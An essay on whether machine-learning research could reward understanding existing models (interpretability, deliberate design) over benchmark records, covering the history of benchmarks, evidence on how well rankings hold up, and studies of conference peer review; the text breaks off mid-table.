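# Can machine-learning research shift from chasing benchmark records to understanding existing models?

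## What would a shift from benchmarks to understanding mean?

In machine learning, programs get their behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer writes. Researchers often judge a new method by its score on a benchmark, a shared dataset or set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule for ranking methods or models. The best score reported so far is the state of the art, or SOTA. Some researchers think the field should also give credit for finding out how existing models work, and should use that knowledge to build better ones. The best known of them is Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability team before co-founding Anthropic, another AI company.

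Most of the models in question are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple processing units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called a weight, which is set by training. During training, the network processes an example, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. After many repetitions, the trained model is essentially a very long list of numbers that no person wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of image recognition, where early layers might come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects, without anyone coding those features by hand. Engineers can therefore have every number in a working system and still not know how it does its job.

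Training the largest models takes a lot of compute, the processing power needed to train, run or study a model. According to the same report, developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the first stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Few organisations can afford this, but some developers release open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and inspect. Others only let outsiders send queries.

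A benchmark score gives fairly narrow information about such a model. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a philosophical study of benchmark practice, treats the score as evidence, given suitable sampling, of how well the model will predict on further cases of the same problem. The score doesn't explain why the model predicts well. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, points out that it can even leave unclear what helped. A team that changes the architecture (the layout of the network), the data and the training recipe together may gain two points without knowing which change produced the gain, or whether one of the changes did harm that the others hid.

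SOTA-chasing is research whose main aim is a new best score. Understanding-focused research aims to explain how trained models behave or why training methods work. It includes interpretability, the study of what a trained model computes internally. Researchers in its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, try to reverse-engineer that computation, roughly as a programmer might recover readable code from a compiled program.

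Olah described one such result in a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, has one pathway that builds up a detector for dog heads facing left and another for dog heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other at every step, since a head cannot face both ways, and at the end the network joins them into a single detector that fires for either. Olah calls a set of neurons and the weights between them a circuit. He sets a high standard for understanding a circuit. He and his colleagues could write the weights of some small pieces by hand, splice them into the network and get the same behaviour. The largest circuit they had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models at the time had hundreds of billions.

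### The proposal of 2019

Our source for Olah's proposal for the field is a second-hand account, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which Evan Hubinger (2019) posted that November on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Hubinger, a safety researcher, wrote it after long exchanges with Olah and warned that everything in it was his own interpretation. Olah commented that it was a "pretty accurate description of my present views", but he declined much of the credit. Where the ideas seemed new, he wrote, the novelty belonged to a wider community loosely clustered around *Distill*, a journal he had founded to publish a different style of machine-learning research (its editors suspended it in 2021).

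The motive was safety. Hubinger listed four ways Olah thought interpretability might reduce the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. The first was auditing, which means inspecting a model before release and starting again if it has learned the wrong thing. The second was deliberate design, and the case for changing the whole field depends mostly on it.

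Deliberate design means improving models by first understanding why they work. Hubinger contrasts it with the routine he takes to be normal, in which a researcher changes something about a model, trains it again and keeps the change if the score goes up, without needing to know why it did. In automated search, a program runs the same loop without a person. In 2019 this meant neural architecture search, where a program proposes and tests network layouts, but it now also includes AI agents that run experiments. Under deliberate design, the researcher would look inside the trained model, find the part responsible for a weakness, work out what is wrong there and choose a change based on that diagnosis. The researcher could still use a benchmark to check the diagnosis.

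Olah also expected the change to raise researchers' standards, and he used bridge building as an analogy. Someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood may see nothing to worry about in a bigger pile, but someone who has watched an engineer analyse the structure will notice when nobody has done the analysis. In machine learning, nobody is alarmed at knowing nothing about the inside of their own model, because that is normal. If partial understanding became normal, researchers might start to see what they still didn't know as a problem.

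Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about aircraft in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. Early designers adjusted wings and control surfaces by trial and error. The Wright brothers then measured lift and drag systematically in a wind tunnel, and aerodynamic theory later turned flight into a predictable branch of engineering. The comparison supports theory less than it first appears to, since the Wrights flew before the full theory existed. They had careful measurements, which are closer to what Olah wanted many researchers to spend their time on.

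In his alternative field, a large share of researchers would study what existing models do instead of building new ones, for example by cataloguing the circuits that appear across different networks. Hubinger's example is a circuit that detects left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combines the two. A catalogue is worth compiling only if its entries recur, and Olah believes they do. He told 80,000 Hours that the same features and circuits form in networks with different architectures and training data, and he compared the work to anatomy, which would be dull if no two animals shared an organ.

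Later evidence is more mixed. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Tigges and colleagues, who followed circuits across model sizes and stages of training and found that the high-level mechanisms stayed consistent while the particular neurons involved changed considerably. In some other settings, even the high-level mechanisms vary. A catalogue may still be possible, but its entries would have to describe mechanisms rather than list neurons, and researchers would have to check each entry in more than one model.

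### Who would do the work

In Hubinger's account, current machine-learning researchers could build such a field by switching to interpretability and deliberate design, or new people could come in from elsewhere. For the newcomers, Olah had in mind neuroscientists, who already trace connections and pathways in animal brains, and systems biologists, who do something similar with proteins and their interactions. Neural networks differ in the details, but he thought these researchers' standards of evidence for claims about circuits, familiarity with recurring motifs and research intuition would carry over. In return, they could expect funding, unexplored territory and much easier experiments. The claim about experiments is plausible because every laboratory can study exactly the same network, which isn't possible with a brain.

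Olah thought three things might attract people already in the field. Interpretability could let researchers without much compute stay relevant while a few laboratories train the largest models. Many of its easier problems were still unsolved, so impressive results should come fairly easily over the following few years. And it fits traditional scientific virtues, which motivate many people, even where the prevailing style of machine learning does not.

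These attractions are not equally secure. The forecast of easy results covered the years just after 2019, so it can now be checked against the record. The argument that analysis takes little compute holds only for open-weight models, because nobody can trace a circuit without access to the weights. The appeal to scientific virtue gives researchers a motive but no funding. Diaz-Rodriguez makes the same appeal when he calls for a return to hypothesis-driven inquiry like that in physics and biology, and he thinks small, sharp experiments would let poorer groups contribute.

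Hubinger identifies academic credit as an obstacle to this shift. Credit, such as accepted papers, citations and prizes, decides who gets hired, promoted and tenured. In machine learning, he writes, it tends to come from conference papers, and reviewers tend to ask whether a paper sets a new state of the art or, more rarely, proves a theoretical result. A young researcher who moved to interpretability could therefore do good work and still damage her career prospects.

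Much of the argument depends on this claim, but Hubinger gives no figures for it. The claim is testimony from insiders, one of whom had founded a journal to fix the problem. Diaz-Rodriguez, a statistician at York University in Toronto, makes a similar complaint in 2026, so it is not confined to Olah's circle. But he is also arguing for a position, and the claim still needs quantitative evidence.

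### Two kinds of understanding

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who commented on Hubinger's post, distinguished two things that "understanding a model" can mean. One is knowing what a particular trained model computes, including what its weights and activations (the signals its neurons produce on a given input) are doing. The other is knowing why an architecture, learning algorithm or training setting is a good choice for some task.

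The dog-head circuit is knowledge about a trained model. Diaz-Rodriguez's example of research on infinitely wide networks is knowledge about a training method. In theory, if a network's layers are infinitely wide, training makes it behave like a much simpler, linear model whose features stay fixed. Nobody can build such a network, but if the result has any bearing on real ones, their early training should closely follow the linear model, and the match should improve with width and fade once the features begin to change. Lee and colleagues compared real networks with their linear versions on CIFAR, a standard benchmark dataset of small images. They weren't trying to set a record score, and they found that the two matched early in training.

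Byrnes thought that knowing what trained models compute is great for safety, while knowing why methods work does a lot for capabilities (what AI systems can do) and not much for safety. He expected researchers to learn why methods work by default, because those who know why an architecture works will outcompete those who leave the choice to automated search. But they would not necessarily learn what trained models compute unless people like Olah made it a priority. If Byrnes is right, the case for changing incentives mainly supports interpretability research.

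Olah answered that many people expect knowledge of trained models to lead to knowledge of methods. He wrote that most experiments give the researcher one or two bits of feedback, on whether the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) went up or down. Looking inside the resulting model could provide orders of magnitude more feedback. For example, a cluster of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect three-dimensional curvature all form in one place, which suggests where to add neurons to make a model handle curvature better. He acknowledged that this was hypothetical, and that someone else had meanwhile added layers, tried a dozen other tweaks and got much better results. He also accepted that if interpretability did start to improve models, it would probably speed up capabilities, but he thought the tradeoff was worthwhile.

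Biderman and colleagues also ask why training gave a model the behaviour it has. Without knowing that history, researchers can describe part of a finished model correctly but misjudge its importance. For example, researchers once thought that neurons that respond to only one class of output offered a promising way to interpret models. Leavitt and Morcos then found that such neurons damage performance, and Ranadive and colleagues explained that this is because they are left over from early training.

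### What the evidence has to settle

The shift could also be partial. Conferences could start to reward explanations while companies keep building models by trial and error, or a company could design its models deliberately while academics still get credit mainly for benchmark results. The claims behind the proposal therefore need to be tested separately. Do reviewers and employers favour benchmark gains, and has that made the published literature worse? Can people with little compute make important discoveries about widely used models? If journals, conferences or funders change what they reward, do researchers change what they do?

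A better model is weak evidence that understanding produces better models. As Biderman and colleagues observe, a team could in principle get the property it wants by searching over enough configurations, without knowing why the winning one works. The evidence would be much more convincing if someone had stated a diagnosis before making the improvement. Even then, the diagnostic method would have to compete with trial and error on cost, and if it succeeded, it might also have sped up capabilities.

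All of this assumes that people can understand powerful models. Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post a year or so later, thought the strongest objection was to this assumption. Hubinger had reported Olah's impression that better image classifiers use concepts closer to human ones. Filan found this weak support, because a network may well use concepts that are easy for people to grasp but hard to recover from its weights. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with human brains, even though the concepts those brains use are human ones.

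## How did benchmark scores become the measure of progress, and what speaks for them?

Researchers took up benchmarks because they had no good way of checking one another's claims. In the early 1960s, several American laboratories were writing programs to read handwritten letters and digits, and each tested its program on its own samples. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, made a shared test. They had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, transferred the 1,800 characters to punch cards, and ran other groups' methods on them. Bledsoe and Browning's method, which they had reported as 78.4% accurate, scored 19.6% on the new characters.

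Highleyman offered to mail the data to anyone who would pay for copying and postage. He warned that a proper standard would need to be better thought out and more complete, but laboratories adopted his data anyway. Bledsoe then trained his method on characters from 40 writers and tested it on characters from the other ten, which was probably the first documented use of separate training and test data. Without this separation, a program can score well just by storing the examples it was trained on.

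### A score that funders could check

Research on machine translation and speech recognition had a bigger problem, because potential funders lost faith in it. In 1966 John Pierce, a respected Bell Labs executive, wrote a pessimistic report on machine translation for the US National Academies of Sciences. Three years later, in a letter to an acoustics journal, he likened the attraction of speech recognition to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based on archives, 45 interviews and some 90,000 papers, reports that Pierce's criticism largely ended funding for computational linguistics from 1970 to 1986, apart from one last attempt at speech recognition in the early 1970s.

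Meanwhile the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, was giving a few elite universities millions of dollars a year for other AI work, with few conditions. According to a DARPA-commissioned history that Koch and Peterson cite, programme managers in the 1980s lacked the expertise to judge the results, and grantees avoided embarrassing one another in front of them. The managers had to rely on body language, including how nervous a speaker looked and how much he sweated. In the late 1980s expert systems, programs built from hand-written if-then rules, failed to deliver what their promoters had promised, and AI lost much of its funding.

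In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed that the agency start awarding grants through contests. DARPA would choose a task, such as transcribing speech, and the competing teams would run their programs on recordings they had never seen. The team whose program got the most words right would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. This became the Common Task Framework, which consists of a defined task with shared data, a hidden test set and an agreed score. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency outside the contest, ran the evaluations so that the teams did not grade their own work.

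Historians disagree about when the framework began. Orr and Kang credit another DARPA manager, Charles Wayne, with introducing it in 1986. The linguist Mark Liberman traces its conventions back to the 1970s, and Campolo's *State-of-the-Art* (2025) follows his account. They all agree that its purpose was to give suspicious funders evidence they could read without trusting the researchers.

Wayne organised the first contest in 1987, between two speech recognisers. A team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules. BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that learns from recordings which words are likely to have produced a sequence of sounds. The statistical model won narrowly. In case the narrow win was a fluke, Wayne repeated the contest the following year with five more teams, and the statistical model won decisively. John Makhoul, who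 helped build it, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had derided such models as "dumb engineering".

Researchers resented the contests at first, and one compared them to being back in first grade. But they soon found they could use the same procedure to test their own work. Orr and Kang report that some groups began testing their systems every hour on data they had set aside, and that some laboratories joined the evaluations without DARPA money. Liberman called the cycle of training and testing addictive. A researcher with a new idea no longer had to wait months for colleagues to form an opinion of it.

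*The Benchmarking Epistemology* attributes the framework's spread to DARPA's authority and resources. Data that anyone could copy also helped. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, put several datasets online in what became the UCI machine learning repository. Other researchers could download a dataset, train on one part of it and compare their results on the rest. In 1993 Bell Labs researchers released MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that remains one of the best-known benchmarks.

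### A prize and a breakthrough

Companies later found they could buy research through contests. By 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, had stopped making much progress on Cinematch, its program for recommending films. It offered $1 million for a model that predicted customers' ratings 10% more accurately than Cinematch, and released 100 million ratings from 480,189 customers. According to Orr and Kang, more than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part, including hobbyists. Academics joined partly for the data, since few people outside companies had ever had access to so much. Netflix kept one test set private so that nobody could tailor a model to it, and published the scores on a leaderboard.

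A team led by AT&T researchers reached the target in June 2009. Netflix paid the prize but never put the winning model into service. The model combined 104 algorithms, and Netflix's engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of running it. Netflix had also launched streaming in 2007 and could now see what people watched and when they stopped, which mattered more to the business than star ratings. The contest had correctly measured progress in predicting ratings, but this was no longer the problem Netflix most needed to solve.

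ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, had a much larger effect. From 2010 to 2017, its organisers ran a contest to classify the photographs. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any rival's. Koch and Peterson call its design nearly identical to that of LeNet, a 1989 network, but AlexNet's makers trained it on graphics cards, which let them increase the number of parameters from about 10,000 to 60 million.

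Neural networks had been out of favour for years, partly because they were so hard to train. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that without a striking result on a benchmark everybody understood, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), and might still not have accepted it by 2023. With such a result, acceptance came quickly. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) dates the new paradigm from 2013, the year LeCun, Bengio and others founded a conference devoted to it.

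### The case for keeping score

These episodes make a strong case for benchmarks, which let researchers settle an argument easily, without first agreeing on a theory. In the decades before 1987, AI had plenty of theories. John McCarthy thought intelligence was logical reasoning and Marvin Minsky thought it came from many limited modules working together, but neither had a test that could have persuaded the other. Koch and Peterson compare the field in those years to philosophy, with schools gathered around charismatic leaders. A contest on recorded speech could show which of two approaches transcribed more words, even though it didn't explain what intelligence was.

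AI has already tried rewarding ideas without a reliable way to test them, and anyone who wants the field to reward understanding has to take that history seriously. The comparison is inexact, because McCarthy and Minsky were theorising about minds in general, while an interpretability researcher can change a weight in a particular network and see whether the predicted effect follows. But researchers would still need some agreed way to judge whether an explanation is good or merely attractive.

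Benchmarks have also helped ideas succeed that experts disliked. Hidden Markov models and neural networks both had low standing before they won on benchmarks, and the people who had derided them could not easily dispute their scores. Reviewers judging on theoretical merit would probably have taken longer to accept them.

The rise of benchmarks has also coincided with very rapid progress. Campolo quotes the statistician David Donoho, who concluded that machine learning has succeeded essentially in the fields that applied the Common Task Framework systematically. This is only a correlation, and part of it may come from selection, since tasks that are easy to score may also be easier to automate. But the 1987 and 2012 contests changed what researchers worked on, so benchmarks probably did more than record progress that would have happened anyway.

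### What Koch and Peterson think it cost

Koch and Peterson accept most of this. They think AI made its most dramatic progress largely because the field gave up the freedom to set its own agenda and judged work by one number. But they object that this also left it with an "epistemic monoculture", a research community built around a few organisations, a narrow line of research and a single value, predictive accuracy. They borrow the term from farming, where a single crop can give enormous yields at the expense of everything else that might have grown there.

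Researchers counted papers on five approaches at 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018. Publications on deep learning took off in 2013, while publication rates for the other approaches stayed roughly flat and so shrank as a share of a growing field. They attribute this partly to incentives. If a paper counts only when it beats the best existing score, researchers are safest making small changes to the method that holds the record. A new approach usually scores worse at first, so researchers who try one have no result to report.

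They also describe a change in how papers present results. Early machine-learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method could stand out by learning from little data. Tables that list only accuracy have largely replaced these plots, and they don't show whether a method is easier to explain or cheaper to train.

Koch and Peterson's own history shows that benchmarks cannot be the only cause of the field's loss of diversity. Researchers competed on benchmarks throughout the 1990s and 2000s, while decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks were each popular at different times. Diversity disappeared only when graphics cards and huge datasets gave one family of methods an advantage the others could not match, and when companies such as Google and Facebook, which had the data and the machines, began to direct the field's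 research. Changing what conferences reward would leave those advantages in place.

A related paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds that deep learning's opacity made it harder to judge work by anything other than benchmark scores. Reviewers who cannot see why a model works have little else to judge it by. If so, interpretability might give reviewers something else to assess, as well as competing with benchmark papers for credit.

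### Why a ranking can outlast the scores

A benchmark is only worth competing on if its results hold elsewhere, and statistical theory gives reasons to doubt that they will. Textbooks advise keeping the test set hidden and using it only once. Machine-learning researchers instead published their test sets online and used them thousands of times, keeping whatever changes raised the score. After enough rounds, a model might do better on those test examples without doing better on anything else.

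Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, tries to explain why this did not ruin the field. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, grants the usual complaints, including that benchmarks narrow research and invite gaming. In an essay for the institute, he argues that benchmarks are useful to science mainly for how they rank models, not for any one model's score. A model's accuracy on one dataset does little to predict its accuracy on another. But if model A beats model B on the first dataset, it will usually beat it on the second too, and a researcher choosing between methods mostly needs to know which is better.

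The best-known test of this is a reconstruction of ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs from Flickr, the original team's source, that were uploaded in a similar period. They showed paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk grids of 48 pictures and asked which contained a given object. At least ten workers saw each picture. The grids included original ImageNet pictures, so the researchers could measure how often workers picked those. They then sampled new pictures that workers picked about as often. After removing mistakes by hand, they had 10,000 images, ten for each of 1,000 categories.

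Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 83% to 72%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. On a more lenient measure, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's top five guesses, the best model's loss was equal to about five years of progress. If years of competition had merely tuned models to the old pictures, the newest models should have lost the most. They lost slightly less. Across all the models, a straight line fitted the results well:

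new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Each one-point gain on the old test came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one, and the models ranked in nearly the same order, with AlexNet 64th on both.

Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were slightly harder, despite their care. When they chose the pictures that workers had picked most often, accuracy rose about 2 points above the original level. Accuracy differed by about 14 points between their easiest and hardest test sets, as much as it did across nearly all the models since AlexNet, even though every picture was correctly labeled. They could not rule out that reusing the test set had caused an equal drop in every model's score, which would leave the models' order unchanged.

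They also offer a simple model of how scores can move while the ranking stays put, though they do not claim it is the true explanation. Suppose each picture has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill *s*, and a classifier is more likely to be right the further its skill exceeds the difficulty. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy on the whole test is

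Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. On a test with harder pictures μ is larger, so every classifier scores lower. But μ and σ are the same for all of them, so the one with the higher *s* still comes out ahead. This depends on each classifier having a single level of skill. If one were better at animals and another at vehicles, a different mix of pictures could reverse their order.

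*Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes ImageNot, a dataset that Hardt's group then designed to match ImageNet only in size and number of categories. Its images come from a noisy web crawl, and the group selected them by their captions, without human curation. When the group trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each showed the same relative improvement over earlier models. This is stronger evidence than the rebuilt ImageNet, because it suggests that researchers had found better methods for classifying images in general.

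The evidence that rankings hold up is weaker when scores are close. In the 2019 re-test, the model that had ranked first with 82.9% came third, and the one that had ranked fourth with 82.5% came first. Both scored 72.2% on the new pictures. The ranking was reliable across a decade of models but not for gaps of half a point, which can be enough for a paper to claim a new state of the art. This may partly explain the "benchmark lottery" described in work that Diaz-Rodriguez cites, in which the choice of test set often matters more than the method in deciding which model wins. Hardt's best cases compare designs that are far apart, on large tests of one task.

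Hardt himself doubts that the old stability carries over to language models. Developers train them on huge amounts of internet text, and outsiders can't tell how much of it resembled the test. A worse model may rank higher because it was trained on more text like the test. He suggests giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them, to even out this difference.

Developers now also test a model on many tasks and combine the results into one ranking. Hardt compares this to an election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, has no perfect way to combine such votes, and he reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order at the top. The more varied the tasks, the more sensitive the ranking is to such irrelevant changes.

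### How benchmarks wear out

A benchmark also becomes saturated once the best models get nearly everything right, and it can then no longer separate them. Researchers usually respond with a harder test, which used to last for years. In July 2025 Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of 50 mathematics problems meant to be hard even for specialists. The best model at the time scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated about 14 months after launch.

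The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch had published the corrected set of 43 problems that June, in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections can explain only part of such a large jump, but they show how hard it has become to write a sound test at this level. Few people can check the answers, and Hardt expects the shortage to get worse as models overtake the people who evaluate them. Using other models as judges doesn't solve this. Hardt reports that they favour models similar to themselves, and that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

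A benchmark can also fail before any model reaches the maximum score. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to change the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of those problems. That is about 82 problems, or one in six of the whole set, even if all the unaudited problems are sound. The auditors also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI competes on this benchmark, so it has an interest in the verdict, but Epoch AI also rated it "Flawed"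 that September.

These faults are harder to excuse than the noise in ImageNot. Hardt's group has shown that unreliable labels need not spoil a ranking, and errors that lower every model's score by about the same amount would not change the order. But a model that has memorised a project's own fix can pass a test that wrongly rejects other correct fixes, so it could rank above a model that is better at programming.

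## Does academic credit reward benchmark gains?

Hubinger thought a young researcher could damage her career by taking up interpretability, because of what conference reviewers look for. Reviewers affect her career indirectly. They decide whether a conference accepts her paper, other researchers decide whether to cite it, and hiring committees then consider both. Benchmark gains could matter a lot at one of these stages and hardly at all at another. There are large datasets on acceptance and some figures on citations, but the claims about hiring rest on testimony.

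### What successful papers have in common

Birhane and colleagues studied what machine-learning researchers value by closely reading 100 of the most highly cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's most prestigious conferences. They went through more than 3,500 sentences and recorded which values each paper promoted.

This kind of coding depends on judgement, so two people annotated 40% of the papers. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), which describes the method, gives their agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. Kappa corrects for the agreement that luck would produce:

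κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of judgements on which the annotators agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Researchers usually call 0.61 substantial agreement, though it is at the bottom of that range.

Performance was the most common value, followed by building on earlier work. Performance appeared in 87% of the papers, according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), which cites the 2021 version of the study.

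The 87% figure can't show that the field rewards SOTA-chasing. Performance is a broader category than record-setting, since a paper can emphasize its method's accuracy without claiming the best score so far. The bigger problem is that the sample includes only highly cited papers. Birhane and colleagues chose them because such papers reflect and shape the discipline's values, which is a sensible way to study values. But they had no less-cited papers for comparison, and those might have promoted performance just as often.

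Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, 870 of which claim a record, and accepts 300 of them by lottery. About 261 of the accepted papers will claim a record. That is 87%, even though nobody looked at the claims. In general,

P(record | accepted) = P(record | submitted) × P(accepted | record) / P(accepted)

The left-hand side is the share of accepted papers that claim a record. The ratio at the end is the reward, the acceptance rate of papers that claim a record divided by the acceptance rate of all papers. The share can be high because the reward is high or because most submitted papers claim a record. Researchers might submit such papers because they enjoy engineering, because a company is paying for the work, or because a benchmark is a convenient way to test an idea. Yearly counts of abstracts that mention the state of the art can't separate these explanations either. Measuring the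 reward also requires data on rejected papers.

### The record as a reviewer's shortcut

The people who say reviewers reward records mostly speak from experience. In *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, Rogers and Augenstein (2020) list "results not surpassing SOTA" (the state of the art) among the easy rules of thumb that reviewers in natural language processing fall back on. They put part of the blame on the task. Conferences ask reviewers to rank a new dataset against a theoretical argument and a faster model, which Rogers and Augenstein call an apples-to-oranges comparison, and nobody has defined how to do it. Reviewers may rely on benchmark scores because they at least look like a common scale.

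*How Can We Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, published in The Gradient, explains that busy reviewers can move on once they have found one reason to justify a low score. The lack of a benchmark record is a quick reason to find, as is clumsy English or an unfashionable topic. Citing Rogers, the article argues that a record is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid contribution, but that reviewers often treat it as the test of whether a paper contributes anything.

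In *Throwback Thursday*, machine-learning researcher Raffel (2026) explains why the habit might get worse over time. He wrote the essay in 2021 and still mostly agreed with it when he published it in 2026. He thinks any committee would accept a few very good papers and reject some very bad ones, but the decision is close to a coin flip for those in the "messy middle". Authors who need acceptances therefore do best by writing many middling papers and resubmitting each one until it gets in. This gives reviewers more to read, so they read less carefully and ask questions such as whether the paper gets state-of-the-art results. Decisions become more random, which gives authors even more reason to resubmit.

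Reviewers would be more tempted to judge a paper by its benchmark results when they don't know its topic well. Someone who knows the topic can judge an explanation on its merits, but someone from another area may understand little except the results table. Authors who can't predict which kind of reviewer they will get have a reason to include a record, even when it isn't the interesting part of the paper.

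*The obsession with SOTA needs to stop*, a 2022 blog post by a machine-learning researcher, calls rejection for failing to beat the state of the art a very common trope. He accepts records themselves, and thinks a reviewer may be right to reject a paper whose only contribution is a record that the evidence doesn't support. But he objects when reviewers reject a paper for missing a record it never claimed. Such rejections would hurt research on understanding existing models, because a paper that explains a model will usually have no new score to report.

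These accounts agree with one another, and Raffel wrote as a reviewer and area chair (a senior reviewer who oversees the others and recommends a decision) as well as an author. But researchers are more likely to write about reviewing after a bad experience, and Raffel's essay begins with his latest round of rejections. The accounts make it very likely that some reviewers use the shortcut, but we can't tell from them how often it changes a decision.

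### What the ICLR records measure

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes reviews, scores and discussions even for rejected papers, so researchers can compare them with accepted ones. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 28,358 submissions from 2017 to 2025. It examined reviewer disagreement, authors' replies, submission timing, code release, and the papers' writing and layout.

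Papers that came with code, data or supplementary material were accepted 44.0% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the rest. Among papers with low or borderline scores, those whose authors replied quickly and at length did better. Jung and colleagues describe several of these patterns as strong effects but acknowledge that their results are correlational. A careful team may both release its code and write a better paper, so the release itself may not have influenced reviewers.

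None of these measures tracks whether a paper claims a record. The closest is the number of tables. Reviewers rated papers with more tables and figures higher for empirical novelty but lower for technical novelty, and rated papers with more tables and equations higher for contribution. But a count of tables doesn't separate those that report records from those that report experiments removing parts of a model one at a time to see what each does.

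*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) examines the reasons reviewers give, using more than 74,000 reviews from 2024 and 2025 with scores from before and after the authors' rebuttals. After rebuttal, 81% of scores stayed the same in 2024 and 75% in 2025. The conference accepted more than half of the papers whose average score rose, compared with 12% in 2024 and 8% in 2025 of those whose average did not change.

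Kargaran and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, categorize the praise and criticism in reviews of 4,000 sampled papers. They then fitted a statistical model to predict each reviewer's initial score from those categories and the length of the comments. Complaints about novelty and contribution had the largest weight (0.47), followed by complaints about experiments (0.32). Praise for results, which includes praise for substantial gains, had a weight of 0.19. Complaints about results, which include complaints about marginal gains, were not on the list of the most important features.

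ICLR reviewers seem to care more about whether an idea is new than about how many points it gains, which is evidence, though not very strong, against the simplest version of the complaint. When reviewers criticised experiments, they often asked for more datasets and for more or better baselines (the existing methods a paper compares itself with). A reviewer who wants more baselines is asking for more benchmark comparisons, even if she would accept a paper that didn't beat them all. Reviewers may also dislike a paper because of its results but give a more respectable reason. And the model didn't predict scores well. On a measure where 1 is perfect prediction, it reached 0.49 with all the features and 0.43 with only the length of the reviewers' comments.

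Reviewing also has a large random component, which makes any one influence hard to detect. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) used real scores from ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2020 to simulate sending each paper to a second set of reviewers and a second area chair. The share of accepted papers that were accepted again fell from 75% for 2017 to 66% for 2020. Adding reviewers barely made decisions more consistent, because area chairs still differed in how strict they were.

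They also found that area chairs favoured well-known universities. Among papers with the same average reviewer score, coming from a top-ten institution improved the chance of acceptance as much as an extra 0.15 points would have. Famous laboratories may also set more records, since they tend to have more compute. If they do, a simple comparison of papers with and without records could show a difference that is due to the famous name rather than the record.

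### A conference that counted explanations

The most direct evidence on whether reviewers reject explanatory work comes from the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading NLP conference. The organisers asked authors what kinds of contribution their paper made, allowing more than one answer. *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) gives the acceptance rate for each kind. One category, the "NLP engineering experiment", consisted mostly of papers proposing methods to improve on the state of the art. Another covered interpretability and model analysis.

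| Contribution | Share of submissions | Acceptance rate with it | Acceptance rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering experiment | 61.5% | 46.7% | 47.3% |
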